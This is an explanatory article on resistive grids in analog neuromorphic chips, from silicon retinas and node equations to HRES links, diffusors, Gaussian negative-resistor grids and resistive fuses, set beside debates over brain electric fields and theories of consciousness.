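# Resistive grids in analog chips compared with the spread of electric fields in the brain

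## What a resistive grid is and why it is compared with the brain's electric fields

A resistive grid is a mesh of electrical junctions, or nodes, on a chip. Resistors, or small transistor circuits that behave like resistors, link each node to its neighbours. There is usually one node for every pixel or silicon neuron. Raising the voltage at one node also raises the voltage at the nodes around it, and the effect weakens with distance. Chip designers have used this spread since the 1980s, notably in silicon retinas, light-sensing chips whose pixels imitate the first layers of the vertebrate retina.

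Active nerve cells in the brain create electric potentials in the salty fluid around them, and these potentials spread and weaken with distance, outwardly much as voltages do in a resistive grid. Some philosophers and scientists think that consciousness depends on the brain's electric fields or its large-scale rhythms, and that an ordinary computer has nothing of the kind, whatever program it runs. The resistive grid is relevant to that debate because voltage physically spreads through its hardware, whereas a program only calculates how it would spread. It is harder to say whether this makes a grid like the brain in any way that matters, and answering that requires some background in electronics and neuroscience.

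### Circuits that compute with voltages and currents

Electric charge tends to flow between two points that differ in electric potential. The difference in potential is the voltage between them, and the flow of charge is the current. An electric field is how steeply the potential changes from place to place. Resistance measures how strongly a component opposes a current, and conductance is its inverse, so a component with high conductance passes a large current for a small voltage. Every node in a circuit also has some capacitance, a capacity to store charge, so its voltage takes time to change. Once the voltages have settled, the total current flowing into a node equals the total current flowing out, which is Kirchhoff's current law.

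An example shows how that law lets a grid compute averages. Suppose a node has three connections of equal conductance, one to its own input at 600 millivolts and two to neighbours at 300 millivolts. The node settles at 400 millivolts, where the current arriving from the input equals the current leaving for the two neighbours. This voltage is the average of 600, 300 and 300, and the circuit reaches it without separate steps for addition and division. The connection to the node's own input is called the leak. The weaker the leak, the less closely each node follows its own input and the farther a signal travels through the grid. The usual measure of that reach is the space constant, the distance, in nodes, over which a signal entering a one-dimensional grid falls to about 37% of its starting value.

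The basic component of most chips is the transistor, in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls the current between two others. A digital circuit uses only the two ends of the transistor's range, fully on and fully off, and treats them as 1 and 0. An analog circuit uses the whole range, so 0.43 volts and 0.44 volts can represent different values. The engineer Diorio describes digital design as giving up most of a device's available states in return for immunity to noise. Mahowald (1992), in *VLSI Analogs of Neuronal Visual Processing*, noted that digital coding lets a chip compute even when its transistors do not quite match, but wastes much of what a single transistor can do.

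Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), estimated how much digital computing wastes in his 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*. A typical digital machine of the time switched about 10,000 transistors to perform one operation. Mead blamed the practice of taking the physics of the transistor, "mashing it down into a 1 or a 0", and then rebuilding operations such as multiplication out of logic gates. Caltech's *Carver Mead Earns Lifetime Contribution Award for Neuromorphic Engineering* credits him with developing very large-scale integration (VLSI), the process that puts thousands of transistors on a single chip. "Analog VLSI" means using such chips for analog circuits, and the first silicon retinas were made with the same standard manufacturing process as digital chips.

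Mead explained that anyone who builds a computer must be able to connect a particular output to certain inputs and no others, so each signal must stay on its own node with as little coupling to other nodes as possible. A layer of silicon dioxide insulates the nodes on a chip, and the fatty membrane of the cell provides the insulation in nervous tissue. Designers of resistive grids deliberately break this rule by coupling nodes together, but only along the connections they have drawn.

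### Neurons and the fluid between them

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. It keeps a voltage of some tens of millivolts across its membrane, and when that voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse. The spike runs along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the contacts where it releases chemicals that make other neurons more or less likely to fire. Nobody in the debates described here denies that spikes and synapses are essential to much of what the brain does.

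Some cells are linked more directly by gap junctions, channels that join the insides of two cells and let current pass between them without a chemical messenger. In many species, gap junctions link the horizontal cells of the retina, which lie just beneath the light receptors and run across the main path of the signal. Together these cells form a continuous electrical network, and the voltage at any point in it is an average of the receptors' signals, weighted toward nearby receptors.

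Current also flows outside the cells. Current that enters a neuron at one place must leave it at another, and it completes its circuit through the fluid in the narrow gaps between cells. Because this fluid and the surrounding tissue conduct, the activity of one group of neurons changes the potential some distance away. This passive spread of current and potential is called volume conduction. It lets an electrode placed between neurons pick up the summed currents of many cells, and the slow part of that recording is called the local field potential. It also lets electrodes on the scalp pick up the largest of the brain's rhythms.

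Ephaptic coupling is the influence of neurons on one another through extracellular electric fields, without synapses or gap junctions. Volume conduction alone does not imply such influence, because a potential can spread through tissue without altering what any neuron in its path does. Experiments have shown that ephaptic effects exist, but their importance is disputed. In *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues (2025), who are sympathetic to field theories of consciousness, treat ephaptic effects as a complement to synaptic effects, which they consider much more significant. The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt suggested in a Scientific American opinion article, *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain’s Electric Fields*, that ephaptic effects may be the primary mechanism of consciousness and cognition. Hunt based this partly on a calculation of how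 much information the fields could in theory carry, but granted that the brain may not reach that figure.

### Where the grid came from

The resistive grid began as a model of the retina. The calculation it performs appears in an 1868 passage, quoted by Mead, in which the physicist Ernst Mach proposed that a point on the retina looks bright or dark according to how its illumination differs from a weighted average of neighbouring points, where the weight falls rapidly with distance. An eye that works this way can make out detail in the shaded and sunlit parts of a scene at the same time, whereas a television camera of the 1980s could not, because it adjusted itself to the average of the entire picture.

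The first electronic version was large and built from separate components. In *An electronic model of the retina*, Fukushima, Yamaguchi and colleagues (1970) described a device with about 700 light receptors and the same number of output cells. Each output cell responded to light at the centre of its own small patch of the image and was inhibited by light around that centre. According to a short history of the field by Delbruck, Li and colleagues (2022), the lateral connections were a mesh of resistors that stood in for the horizontal cells. Their paper, *Utility and Feasibility of a Center Surround Event Camera*, proposes a new grid for cameras whose pixels signal only changes in brightness.

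Mead and his student Misha Mahowald put the idea on a chip, described in *A Silicon Model of Early Visual Processing* (1988). It had 48 by 48 pixels. Each receptor fed a node of a hexagonal grid, and resistive links connected each node to its six neighbours. An amplifier in each pixel took the difference between the receptor's signal and the local average on the grid, and the outputs showed many of the characteristics of cells in a living retina. The lateral "resistors" were themselves transistor circuits, because the manufacturing process offered no true resistor of high enough value. Delbruck (2023), in *Silicon retina history, live demo, and whiteboard pixel design*, calls the chip the first silicon retina on an integrated circuit. In *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2023), Mead credited Mahowald with introducing him to the retina.

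The chip was based on the general idea that the physics of a device can carry out the computation. In Mead's account, the designer starts with what the hardware already does instead of forcing it to imitate logic gates. Currents that meet at a node add up, by Kirchhoff's law, without extra circuitry. The capacitance of the node sums the incoming current over time. At very low currents, the current through a transistor grows exponentially with the voltage on its gate, much as the current through a nerve membrane grows with the voltage across it. A circuit built from such operations is "neuromorphic", Mead's word for systems organised on the principles of the nervous system. The resistive grid is perhaps the plainest example, because its computation consists of current spreading through it.

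The circuits were not meant to be replicas of the biology. Maher, DeWeerth and colleagues (1989), in *Implementing Neural Architectures Using Analog VLSI Circuits*, listed differences as well as parallels. A neuron may connect to several thousand others, far more than a component on a chip could, and silicon works in nanoseconds while neurons take milliseconds. In an earlier article for general readers, *Neural Hardware for Vision*, Mead (1987) compared the biology to a soaring bird, which is an excellent model for a glider even though nobody would build the glider with feathers. Mead and Mahowald's grid represents horizontal cells joined by gap junctions, and so models current passing between the insides of cells. It does not model the fluid outside the cells, where volume conduction takes place. Its inventors therefore did not draw the comparison between a grid and the electric fields of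 the cortex.

### Two views on which the hardware matters

The reason for this comparison comes from the study of consciousness, in the sense of felt experience. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Many philosophers hold that whether a system has a mind depends only on how it is organised, not on what it is made of. On that position, a resistive grid could have no special importance for consciousness, since a digital program with the same organisation would do equally well. Two families of views reject this position.

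Field-based theories hold that consciousness is, or depends on, a physical field, usually the brain's electromagnetic field. McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, argues that a field is a single thing that extends through space, and can therefore unite information spread across the brain's separate cells. He doubts that present computers meet this condition, because engineers take great care to stop one component's field from disturbing another. Percy and colleagues, who identified 21 such theories, add that a program can approximate a field's behaviour without producing the field. They also found that no experiment has yet directly confirmed the mechanisms these theories propose.

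On a dynamics-based view, consciousness depends on a pattern of physical activity that the hardware itself must have. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, thinks the slow, diffuse electrical oscillations that span large parts of the brain probably contribute to consciousness, though he stresses how unsettled the evidence is. A computer can model such rhythms, but he considers this different from physically having them. Milinkovic (2026), in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, argues that the hardware matters because continuous processes in the brain, such as changing voltages and drifting ions, constantly shape discrete events such as spikes, and the computation cannot be cleanly separated from the material that performs it. Both allow that a new kind of hardware, and not only living tissue, might support consciousness.

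### Two questions to keep apart

If new hardware might be enough for consciousness, a chip whose elements actually share their voltages looks like a natural candidate. Comparing such a chip with the brain raises two separate questions, and a yes to the first wouldn't settle the second. The first is whether the spread of voltage through a resistive grid resembles the spread of potential through the fluid between cortical neurons. The second is whether a machine built with this coupling would meet the conditions that field-based and dynamics-based theorists set for consciousness.

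Physicists can answer the first question with equations and measurements, without a theory of consciousness. The second question is about what would follow if a given theory of consciousness were true, so even someone who thinks the theory is false can work out the answer. A machine that met the theory's conditions would be conscious only if the theory were correct.

A grid's signals may spread as the cortex's fields do, yet the grid may lack what consciousness requires. A digital program can solve the grid's equations and print the voltage at every node to any desired precision, so if the grid's pattern of spread resembles the cortex's, the program's does too. Theorists of both kinds deny that such a program has what consciousness requires, so they cannot treat a matching pattern as sufficient. Unlike the program's simulated grid, a real grid has current flowing through it, but that current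 may not be the right sort of physical activity. The grid may also differ from the cortex in the respect a theorist cares about. In McFadden's theory, the brain's field must act back on the firing of neurons, and a grid could match the cortex perfectly in how its signals weaken with distance even if nothing on the chip responded to them. Godfrey-Smith is concerned with rhythms, and a mesh of plain resistors and capacitors does not sustain an oscillation on its own.

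Answering no to the first question would not settle the second. McFadden sketches a computer that would combine ordinary logic with resonators, waveguides and embedded antennas. He expects it to be conscious, even though it would look very little like cortical tissue, because a field would take part in its computing.

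## How a signal spreads through a grid: the equations

Comparing a grid with cortical tissue requires knowing how far a signal spreads through the grid, how fast, and in what shape. The equation for a single node determines all three. It follows from Kirchhoff's current law and two facts about components: the current through a resistor R is the voltage across it divided by R, and the current that charges a capacitance C is C times the rate at which its voltage changes.

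### The equation for one node

Let Vₙ be the voltage of node n, and Uₙ the voltage of that node's own input, for example the output of a light receptor. The leak that joins the two has conductance G, each link to a neighbour has resistance R, and Vⱼ is the voltage of neighbour j. Any current that arrives at the node and does not leave again must charge its capacitance, so

C dVₙ/dt = G(Uₙ − Vₙ) + (1/R) Σⱼ (Vⱼ − Vₙ)

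The left side is the charging current. Mead and Mahowald pointed out that the resistive elements on a chip have an unavoidable capacitance to the silicon beneath them, much as the membranes of horizontal cells have a capacitance to the surrounding fluid, so designers do not have to add any. The first term on the right is the current from the input, which is positive when the input voltage is higher than the node voltage. The sum is the current from the neighbours, of which there are two in a chain, four in a square grid and six in a hexagonal one.

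The equation is linear, so doubling every input doubles every voltage, and the response to many inputs is the sum of the responses to each one alone. It is therefore enough to work out what a single input does. Resistors built from transistors are linear only for small voltage differences, so the results below apply to them only within that range.

### A chain of nodes

The simplest grid is a long chain. Suppose that the input to node 0 is at some voltage U₀, that all the other inputs are at zero, and that the voltages have settled, so that the charging current is zero. Multiplying the equation by R then gives, for every node except node 0,

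Vₙ₊₁ − (2 + RG)Vₙ + Vₙ₋₁ = 0

Mahowald solved this by supposing that each voltage is a fixed fraction γ of the one before it, so that Vₙ = V₀γⁿ. The equation becomes γ² − (2 + RG)γ + 1 = 0, and the solution that dies away with distance is

γ = 1 + RG/2 − √(RG) √(1 + RG/4)

The other root is greater than 1 and describes a voltage that grows without limit away from the source, which cannot happen in a long chain with one input. The signal loses the same proportion at every step, so it decays exponentially and equally in both directions.

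If the nodes are close together compared with the reach of the signal, the chain behaves like a continuous cable, and the result simplifies to

V(x) = V₀ e^(−|x|/L), with L = 1/√(RG)

Here x is the distance in nodes and L is the space constant. Mahowald explained the formula intuitively, saying that a small R does little to resist the signal as it moves along the chain and a small G lets little of it escape. Because of the square root, doubling L requires a leak four times weaker. The approximation is good even when L is only 1, where the exact ratio between neighbouring nodes is 0.382 and the cable formula gives 0.368. At L = 10 the two differ by less than one part in 20,000.

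The space constant also determines how strongly an input affects its own node. Mahowald's result for the chain is

V₀ = U₀/√(1 + 4/(RG)) = U₀/√(1 + 4L²)

The farther an input's effect spreads, therefore, the smaller its peak. At L = 10, a single input changes the voltage of its own node by only about 5% of the input voltage, because current flows away to neighbours whose inputs are at zero. If all the inputs rise by the same amount, no current flows sideways and every node's voltage rises by that amount too. The responses that one input produces at all the nodes add up to exactly the input voltage, so each node's voltage is a weighted average of the inputs.

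The calculation changes if the grid feeds back to its own inputs. In a later chip by Mahowald and Mead, a rise in a node's voltage lowered the output of the receptor that fed it. If the receptor's output falls by H millivolts for every millivolt the node rises, the leak has an effective conductance of G(1 + H). The signal still decays exponentially, but more steeply. The capacitances that Mahowald estimated for a test circuit imply an H of about 6, so the signal would reach a little over a third as far as in a passive chain with the same R and G.

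### Two dimensions

In a flat grid, current from a single node spreads out in all directions, and the voltage falls more steeply near the source than it does in a chain. With many nodes per space constant, the grid behaves like a continuous resistive sheet, for which the node equation becomes

τ ∂V/∂t = L²∇²V − V + U, with τ = C/G

The Laplacian, ∇², measures the curvature of the voltage across the sheet. It is positive where a point's voltage is below the average of its surroundings, so current flows in. The equation describes diffusion with a leak. Horn (1988) noted in *Parallel Networks for Machine Vision* that the voltage on a sheet with capacitance and no input follows the heat equation, so a spot of charge spreads into a bell-shaped Gaussian curve whose width grows as the square root of time. The leak lowers the whole curve as it widens. The space constant is roughly the distance that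 charge diffuses before it leaks away.

For a steady input at a single point, the voltage at distance r is proportional to K₀(r/L), where K₀ is the modified Bessel function of order zero. Far from the source, K₀ falls slightly faster than an exponential. Close to the source it rises as the negative logarithm of r, and at the source it is infinite. In a real grid the voltage stays finite because the source is a node at a finite distance from its neighbours, so the continuous formula cannot give the height of the peak. Horn knew of no closed formula for the response of either the square or the hexagonal grid, though the response is easy to compute numerically.

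Feinstein's *The Hexagonal Resistive Network and the Circular Approximation* (1988) analysed the discrete case. According to Delbruck and colleagues, it showed that L = 1/√(RG) still holds approximately in a two-dimensional mesh when L is much greater than 1. However, expanding the sum over six neighbours instead of four gives a space constant, in node spacings, about 22% longer for the same R and G. Six evenly spaced neighbours also approximate a circle better than four do, so the signal spreads more evenly in all directions. In both layouts, the spread is least circular near the source and when L is small.

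An edge between a bright and a dark region is easier to analyze than a point. If the image does not vary along the edge, current flows only across it, and the grid acts as a chain. Mahowald tested the theory this way on a silicon retina. The response decayed exponentially on one side of an edge, and the space constant varied with the control voltages as predicted. Its size differed from the prediction by a factor of about two, and Mahowald suggested possible causes, such as an inaccurate calibration of the pixel spacing. The measurements therefore support the form of the law more firmly than they support any value of L calculated from a chip's layout.

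### Coarse and fine patterns

The same behaviour can be described by how the grid responds to stripes. Suppose the inputs vary smoothly from high to low and back again over a wavelength of λ nodes. The node voltages then show the same stripes, with their height multiplied by

1/(1 + (2πL/λ)²)

At L = 10, stripes 200 nodes apart keep 91% of their height, stripes 63 nodes apart keep half, and stripes 20 nodes apart keep 9%. The grid is thus a low-pass filter, which preserves coarse patterns and smooths away fine ones. The subtraction in a silicon retina does the reverse and keeps the fine detail.

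### A worked example

The camera proposed by Delbruck and colleagues provides realistic numbers. In a common manufacturing process, a strip of polysilicon 1 micrometre wide and 5 micrometres long has a resistance of about 10 kilo-ohms. For a space constant of 10 nodes, the leak must then be

G = 1/(RL²) = 1/(10,000 ohms × 100) = 1 microsiemens

which is the conductance of a 1-megohm resistor. The leak is thus a hundred times weaker than a single lateral connection. A simple transistor amplifier can supply it with a bias current of about G times the thermal voltage, which is 25 millivolts at room temperature. That comes to 25 nanoamperes per node, or 25 milliamperes for a million nodes. Delbruck and colleagues, who were estimating only orders of magnitude, put the figure at about 10 nanoamperes per node.

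The table gives the settled voltages in a long chain and in a large square grid after one input rises 100 millivolts above all the others. Distance in the grid is measured along a row.

| Distance from source (nodes) | Chain (millivolts) | Chain (% of source node) | Square grid (millivolts) | Square grid (% of source node) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.99 | 100 | 0.64 | 100 |
| 1 | 4.52 | 90 | 0.39 | 61 |
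| 5 | 3.03 | 61 | 0.15 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 37 | 0.067 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.0055 | 0.9 |

In the square grid, the signal from a single input falls to 10% of its peak after one space constant, compared with 37% for chains and straight edges. Even at its own node, a single input has an effect of less than 1% of the input voltage, because hundreds of other inputs contribute to the average there. A large patch of inputs that rise together has a much greater effect.

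### How long the grid takes to settle

If every input jumps by the same amount, no current flows between nodes, and each node charges through its own leak. The remaining error falls to 37% in a time

τ = C/G = RCL²

With the 10-kilo-ohm resistors above and a capacitance of 1 picofarad per node, τ is 1 microsecond. Delbruck and colleagues deliberately assumed a resistance ten times higher and obtained 10 microseconds, still about ten times faster than their quickest photoreceptor. They concluded that the grid would in effect respond instantly. But they set τ to 2 milliseconds in their computer simulation because the realistic value made the step-by-step calculation extremely slow.

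Finer patterns settle sooner because charge has a shorter distance to travel. Stripes of wavelength λ approach their final amplitude 1 + (2πL/λ)² times as fast as a uniform change does, where L is the grid's length constant. No pattern overshoots, so the grid doesn't oscillate on its own, though it will pass on a slow oscillation from its inputs.

The grid's reach and speed can be set separately. The space constant L depends on the product of R and G, so making G ten times larger and R ten times smaller leaves L unchanged and makes the grid settle ten times faster. Mahowald checked on the chip that L stays unchanged by changing the bias currents of the resistors and the leaks together by a factor of more than 1,000. The shape of the settled response to an edge stayed essentially the same. To make the example grid work on the millisecond scale of neurons, a designer could keep L at 10 and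 the capacitance at 1 picofarad, but would need lateral resistors of 10 megohms.

### What happens without a leak

As G approaches zero, both the space constant L and the settling time grow without limit. In a finite grid, once L is much greater than the grid's width, every node settles close to the plain average of all the inputs, and the source of a signal can no longer be located from the node voltages.

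When the leak is exactly zero, the inputs are disconnected, and signals can enter only as currents injected into the nodes. The equation then determines only the voltage differences between nodes, because adding 1 volt to every node changes no current. If current keeps entering and has no way out, the voltage of the whole grid rises indefinitely. The designer must therefore hold some node, or the boundary, at a fixed voltage. Horn makes the same point mathematically, noting that the Laplacian removes part of the signal and that a unique solution requires boundary conditions.

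If the current can leave the grid, the voltage settles into a pattern that depends on the number of dimensions. In *Application of the lattice Green's function for calculating the resistance*, Cserti (1999) calculated the resistance between any two nodes of an infinite grid without a leak. This resistance is the voltage difference that a unit current produces when it enters at one node and leaves at the other. In a chain, it is R times the number of steps. In a square grid, it is R/2 between neighbours and grows without limit, as the logarithm of the distance. With 10-kilo-ohm resistors, that means 5 kilo-ohms between neighbours, 12.5 at a distance of 10 nodes and 19.8 at 100. In a cubic grid with the same resistors, it levels off at about 5.05 kilo-ohms as the distance increases.

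In an infinite flat grid without a leak, the voltage changes with the logarithm of the distance from the source, so it never levels off. In a leaky grid, K₀ follows the same logarithm near the source, but the voltage falls off faster beyond a distance of about L. In three dimensions, current can spread out more, so the voltage approaches a fixed value far from the source even without a leak. This difference matters for the comparison with the brain because cortical tissue conducts in three dimensions, while most grids on chips are flat.

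Real grids also have edges. Bairamkulov and Friedman (2020), in *Effective Resistance of Finite Two-Dimensional Grids Based on Infinity Mirror Technique*, caution that assuming an infinite grid is useful for large grids far from their boundaries, but not near a boundary or in a small grid. A leak reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the worked example, an input at the end of the chain would raise its own node by 9.5 millivolts instead of 5, because current can spread along the chain in only one direction. If Mead and Mahowald's grid of 48 by 48 pixels had a space constant of 10 nodes, about two thirds of its nodes would lie within one space constant of an edge.

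## Circuits that act as the lateral resistor

The resistor between neighbouring nodes was the hardest part of the grid to make on an early chip. *Integrated sensor and processor for visual images*, a patent on a silicon retina with 48 by 48 pixels, explains why. The grid had to average over time as well as space, on the time scale of motion in a scene. Because a pixel has little room for a capacitor, this required a resistance of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ ohms, according to the patent. With a capacitance of 1 picofarad, a resistance of 10¹¹ ohms gives a time constant RC of a tenth of a second.

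Ordinary conductors on a chip have far less resistance than this. The polysilicon strip in the worked example has a resistance of 10 kilo-ohms per 5 micrometres, so a strip of 10¹¹ ohms would be 50 metres long. Undoped polysilicon has a much higher resistance, and makers of memory chips used it for that reason, but many commercial processes did not include it, so designers used transistors instead.

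### Mead's horizontal resistor

Mead's horizontal resistor circuit, or HRES, places two transistors in series between neighbouring nodes. A bias circuit at each node holds the gates of the adjoining transistors a set amount above the node's voltage. An adjustable bias current determines that amount and the largest current the link can carry, I_sat. The gate voltage has to follow the node's voltage because the strength of the link would otherwise change exponentially as the node's voltage changed. One bias circuit of six transistors serves all six links at a hexagonal node, so the lateral connections use 12 transistors per pixel.

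If the nodes at the two ends differ by a voltage ΔV, the current between them is

I = I_sat tanh(ΔV/V₀)

where V₀ is about 80 millivolts. For small differences the hyperbolic tangent nearly equals its argument, and the link behaves like a resistor of V₀/I_sat. An I_sat of 1 nanoampere gives 80 megohms, and 1 picoampere gives 80 gigaohms. For large differences the hyperbolic tangent levels off at 1, and the current stays at I_sat.

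This shape follows from how a transistor conducts at low currents. The current is the difference between two opposing flows of charge, one from each end. When the voltages at the ends are almost equal, the flows nearly cancel, and the current is proportional to ΔV. As ΔV grows, one flow shrinks toward zero, leaving the other, whose size depends on the bias. In the patent's measurements, the current rose in proportion to the voltage up to about 100 millivolts in either direction and then levelled off.

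Mead and Mahowald considered this saturation an advantage. If a pixel fails and its node sticks 4 volts away from its neighbours, each ordinary resistor of V₀/I_sat connecting them would carry 50 times I_sat. HRES links limit the current to I_sat, so the damage stays local and small. Links between working pixels seldom saturate, because the grid spreads an edge over many of them. At a straight edge in a grid with L = 10, the largest voltage difference between neighbouring nodes is about 5% of the difference between the inputs on the two sides.

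The circuit's main weakness is mismatch, the slight differences between manufactured transistors that were designed to be identical. The two ends of an HRES link have separate bias circuits, so mismatch makes the link saturate at a different current in each direction. This does little harm in an evenly lit scene, because the current is still zero, apart from a tiny leakage, when the two node voltages are equal.

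The amplifiers that serve as leaks also have errors, typically an offset of about 20 millivolts between the input voltage and the voltage toward which the amplifier drives the node. The grid averages these offsets along with the signals. In a square grid with L = 10, independent offsets of 20 millivolts leave a variation of only about 0.6 millivolts from node to node. However, the errors of a pixel's own receptor and output amplifier enter a silicon retina's output in full. Mahowald reported that the first retina gave a mottled picture because the variations in brightness within an evenly lit scene were about as small as the mismatch. In very dim light, the receptor voltage also came so close to the supply voltage that the bias circuits could no longer control the links properly.

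### The diffusor

A single transistor can replace the HRES link if currents, rather than voltages, carry the signal. In *A Contrast Sensitive Silicon Retina with Reciprocal Synapses*, Boahen and Andreou named a transistor used this way a diffusor. The grid stays linear even when the voltage across the diffusor varies far beyond the small range in which a transistor behaves like a resistor.

The reason lies in the exponential law that a transistor obeys at low currents. Let V₁ and V₂ be the voltages at its two ends and W the voltage on its gate, all measured from the silicon beneath. The current from end 2 to end 1 is then

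I = I₀ e^(W/nθ) (e^(−V₁/θ) − e^(−V₂/θ))

Here θ is the thermal voltage, about 25 millivolts, n is a factor between 1 and 2, and I₀ is a constant that depends on the transistor's dimensions and threshold. The gate voltage appears only in the first factor, and each end contributes its own separate term. Now define Q = −e^(−V/θ) for every node, and g = I₀ e^(W/nθ) for every transistor. The law becomes

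I = g(Q₂ − Q₁)

which has the form of Ohm's law. Vittoz (1994), in *Analog VLSI Signal Processing*, called Q a pseudo-voltage and g a pseudo-conductance.

All the transistors that meet at a node share its voltage V and hence its Q. Kirchhoff's current law therefore gives the same linear equation at each node as in a grid of resistors, with Q in place of the voltage. Doubling every current that enters the grid doubles every current within it, but shifts the actual voltages by only θ ln 2, or about 17 millivolts. Boahen and Andreou explained this linearity physically: charge diffuses through the transistor at a rate proportional to the difference in charge-carrier concentration between its two ends, much as ions diffuse through the pores of a gap junction. The gate multiplies both concentrations by the same factor and so acts like an adjustable pore size.

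For the leak, each node has a second transistor that leads to a voltage at which Q is practically zero. The current through this transistor is the node's output. If the lateral and leak transistors have the same dimensions and gate voltages W_lat and W_leak, the space constant is

L = √(g_lat/g_leak) = e^((W_lat − W_leak)/2nθ)

Vittoz's own circuit uses transistors of the opposite polarity, which reverses the signs. If nθ is 40 millivolts, an L of 10 requires a difference of 184 millivolts between the two gate voltages, and another 55 millivolts doubles L. A user can retune the whole chip by changing these two voltages.

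Vittoz estimated that the grid stays linear over three to six factors of ten in current, and Boahen and Andreou put the range at five or more. Over that range, the node voltages change by no more than about 0.2 to 0.4 volts. The grid also stays linear at higher currents, where the exponential law fails, provided that all the transistors have the same gate voltage. The designer can then no longer adjust L electrically and must fix it through the width and length of each transistor. All of this depends on the separation between the effects of the transistor's two ends, which Vittoz, Enz and Krummenacher (2003) added gradually breaks down as the channel gets shorter.

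Boahen and Andreou's circuit has a nonlinearity that does not appear in the derivation above. The node voltage acts on one end of the diffusor but on the gate of the transistor that carries the node's signal, and a gate controls the channel only about 75% as effectively as an end does. As a result, doubling the signal current at a node multiplies its effect on the diffusor by 2.5 instead of 2. Boahen and Andreou called this a small departure from the ideal. Vittoz called the remaining nonlinearity important and designed a retina cell in which the node voltage acts only on the ends of the transistors.

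Mismatch is a worse problem here than in the HRES because the exponential that makes the grid linear also magnifies small differences in threshold. In Vittoz's example, paired transistors differ by 5 millivolts (root mean square) in threshold and by 2% in their other properties. At low currents, a 5-millivolt difference changes the current by 5/40, or 12.5%, for a combined error of about 13%. At high currents the error falls toward 2%, but the gates no longer set L independently. Averaging does not remove the error from the output, because the output is the current in a single leak transistor. Even when strong coupling gives neighbouring nodes nearly the same Q, each leak turns it into a current with its own 13% error.

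A grid can still reduce the effects of mismatch in the circuits that feed it. Boahen and Andreou built a grid for the horizontal cells and also coupled neighbouring light receptors to each other. Averaging among the receptors lost some sharpness but revealed faint patterns that mismatch would otherwise have hidden.

### Fixed resistors with an adjustable leak

The polysilicon resistor became practical once designers no longer wanted a slow grid. Delbruck and colleagues proposed their event camera partly to suppress the many signals caused by flickering lamps. To do this, the grid must follow the receptors almost instantly. In such a grid, the 10-kilo-ohm strips from the worked example can serve as the lateral links, and only the leak, which still controls L, needs transistors.

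A strip of polysilicon also matches its neighbours better than an HRES link does. In the process that Delbruck and colleagues considered, strips 100 micrometres long and 2 micrometres wide have a mismatch within 5% at three standard deviations. They expected about 10% for the much smaller strip that fits along one side of a pixel. The leak transistors match poorly, but a large L averages over many of them. Constant offsets also matter little, because the camera's pixels respond only to changes. They estimated that the surround would add about 20% to the circuit's area and need around ten fewer large transistors than a design with HRES.

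The designer gives up independent control of reach and speed, because L determines the settling time when R is fixed. A small L also increases the leak current, which grows as 1/L². Reducing L from 10 to 1 raises the current from 25 nanoamperes to 2.5 microamperes per node, or 2.5 amperes for a million pixels. Delbruck and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, and *Neural Ganglion Sensors* (2025) still described it as a suggestion for future hardware.

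### Negative resistors and Gaussian smoothing

All the grids described so far respond to a single input with a sharp peak. In a chain, the exponential curves on the two sides of the source meet in a cusp, where the slope changes abruptly. The cusp is a drawback if the next stage detects edges by measuring how steeply brightness changes, because each speck of noise produces its own cusp. A Gaussian curve has a rounded top and thinner tails, and theoretical work on edge detection supports using it to smooth noisy images.

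Kobayashi, White and Abidi (1991), in *An Active Resistor Network for Gaussian Filtering of Images*, obtained a nearly Gaussian response by adding negative resistors. A negative resistor passes current from the lower voltage to the higher one, and so needs a power supply. Their derivation starts from a quantity that a well-smoothed set of node voltages Vₙ should minimise, given the inputs Uₙ:

E = Σ (Vₙ − Uₙ)² + λ Σ (Vₙ₊₁ + Vₙ₋₁ − 2Vₙ)²

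The first sum penalises departures from the inputs and the second penalises curvature. The constant λ sets the balance between them. At the minimum, the derivative of E with respect to each Vₙ is zero, which gives

(Vₙ − Uₙ) + λ[6Vₙ − 4(Vₙ₊₁ + Vₙ₋₁) + (Vₙ₊₂ + Vₙ₋₂)] = 0

This has the form of Kirchhoff's current law for a chain. The term with the factor 4 represents ordinary resistors between nearest neighbours. The term for neighbours two steps away has the opposite sign and is a quarter of the size, so it represents negative resistors with four times the resistance. An ordinary grid minimises a similar sum, but its second term penalises differences between neighbours instead of curvature.

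The new grid's width grows only as the fourth root of the leak resistance, whereas L in an ordinary grid grows as the square root. To double the width, Kobayashi and colleagues had to increase the leak resistance by a factor of 16. Boahen and Andreou's retina approximates the same smoothing equation, and the same fourth-root relationship, without negative resistors, because its two coupled layers of diffusors each contribute one Laplacian.

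Kobayashi and colleagues chose a hexagonal layout for their two-dimensional grid because the response of a square one fell off too quickly along the diagonals. Their chip had 45 by 40 nodes and more than 100,000 transistors. To make a negative resistor, they added an amplifier circuit to an ordinary one to reverse its current. One 11-transistor circuit did this for all six resistors at a node. Both kinds of resistor were made of the same material, so the 1-to-4 ratio of their resistances depended only on their shapes.

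The width of the measured response at half its height ranged from 4.7 to 9.4 pixels as the leak changed. The curve had the rounded top that only negative resistors could have produced, but with so few pixels the group could not confirm that it was Gaussian. The chip settled 20 microseconds after a change in the light. A simulation of an 8-by-8 portion of the mesh settled in less than 2 microseconds, and the group suspected that slow light receptors caused most of the difference.

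The chip consumed 2 watts, three quarters of which came from an unnecessarily large current in the adjustable-leak circuit. The heat produced a false image, brightest at the centre, which the group had to measure and subtract. Wiring also took up space, since every node connects to 12 others, and the active circuits filled only 57% of each cell. Transistor matching determined how evenly the mesh responded across the chip. The group judged the evenness acceptable, although one of the three chips they compared deviated strongly toward its edge.

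### The resistive fuse

A linear grid, whether Gaussian or exponential, blurs an object's outline along with the noise. The resistive fuse avoids this by disconnecting two nodes when their voltages differ too much. For small differences it behaves like a resistor. Beyond a certain voltage its current falls toward zero, whereas the current in an HRES link stays at I_sat. Unlike a household fuse, it reconnects when the difference shrinks again. *Resistive Fuses* (Harris, Koch and colleagues, 1989) described it as the first hardware circuit to include explicit breaks of this kind.

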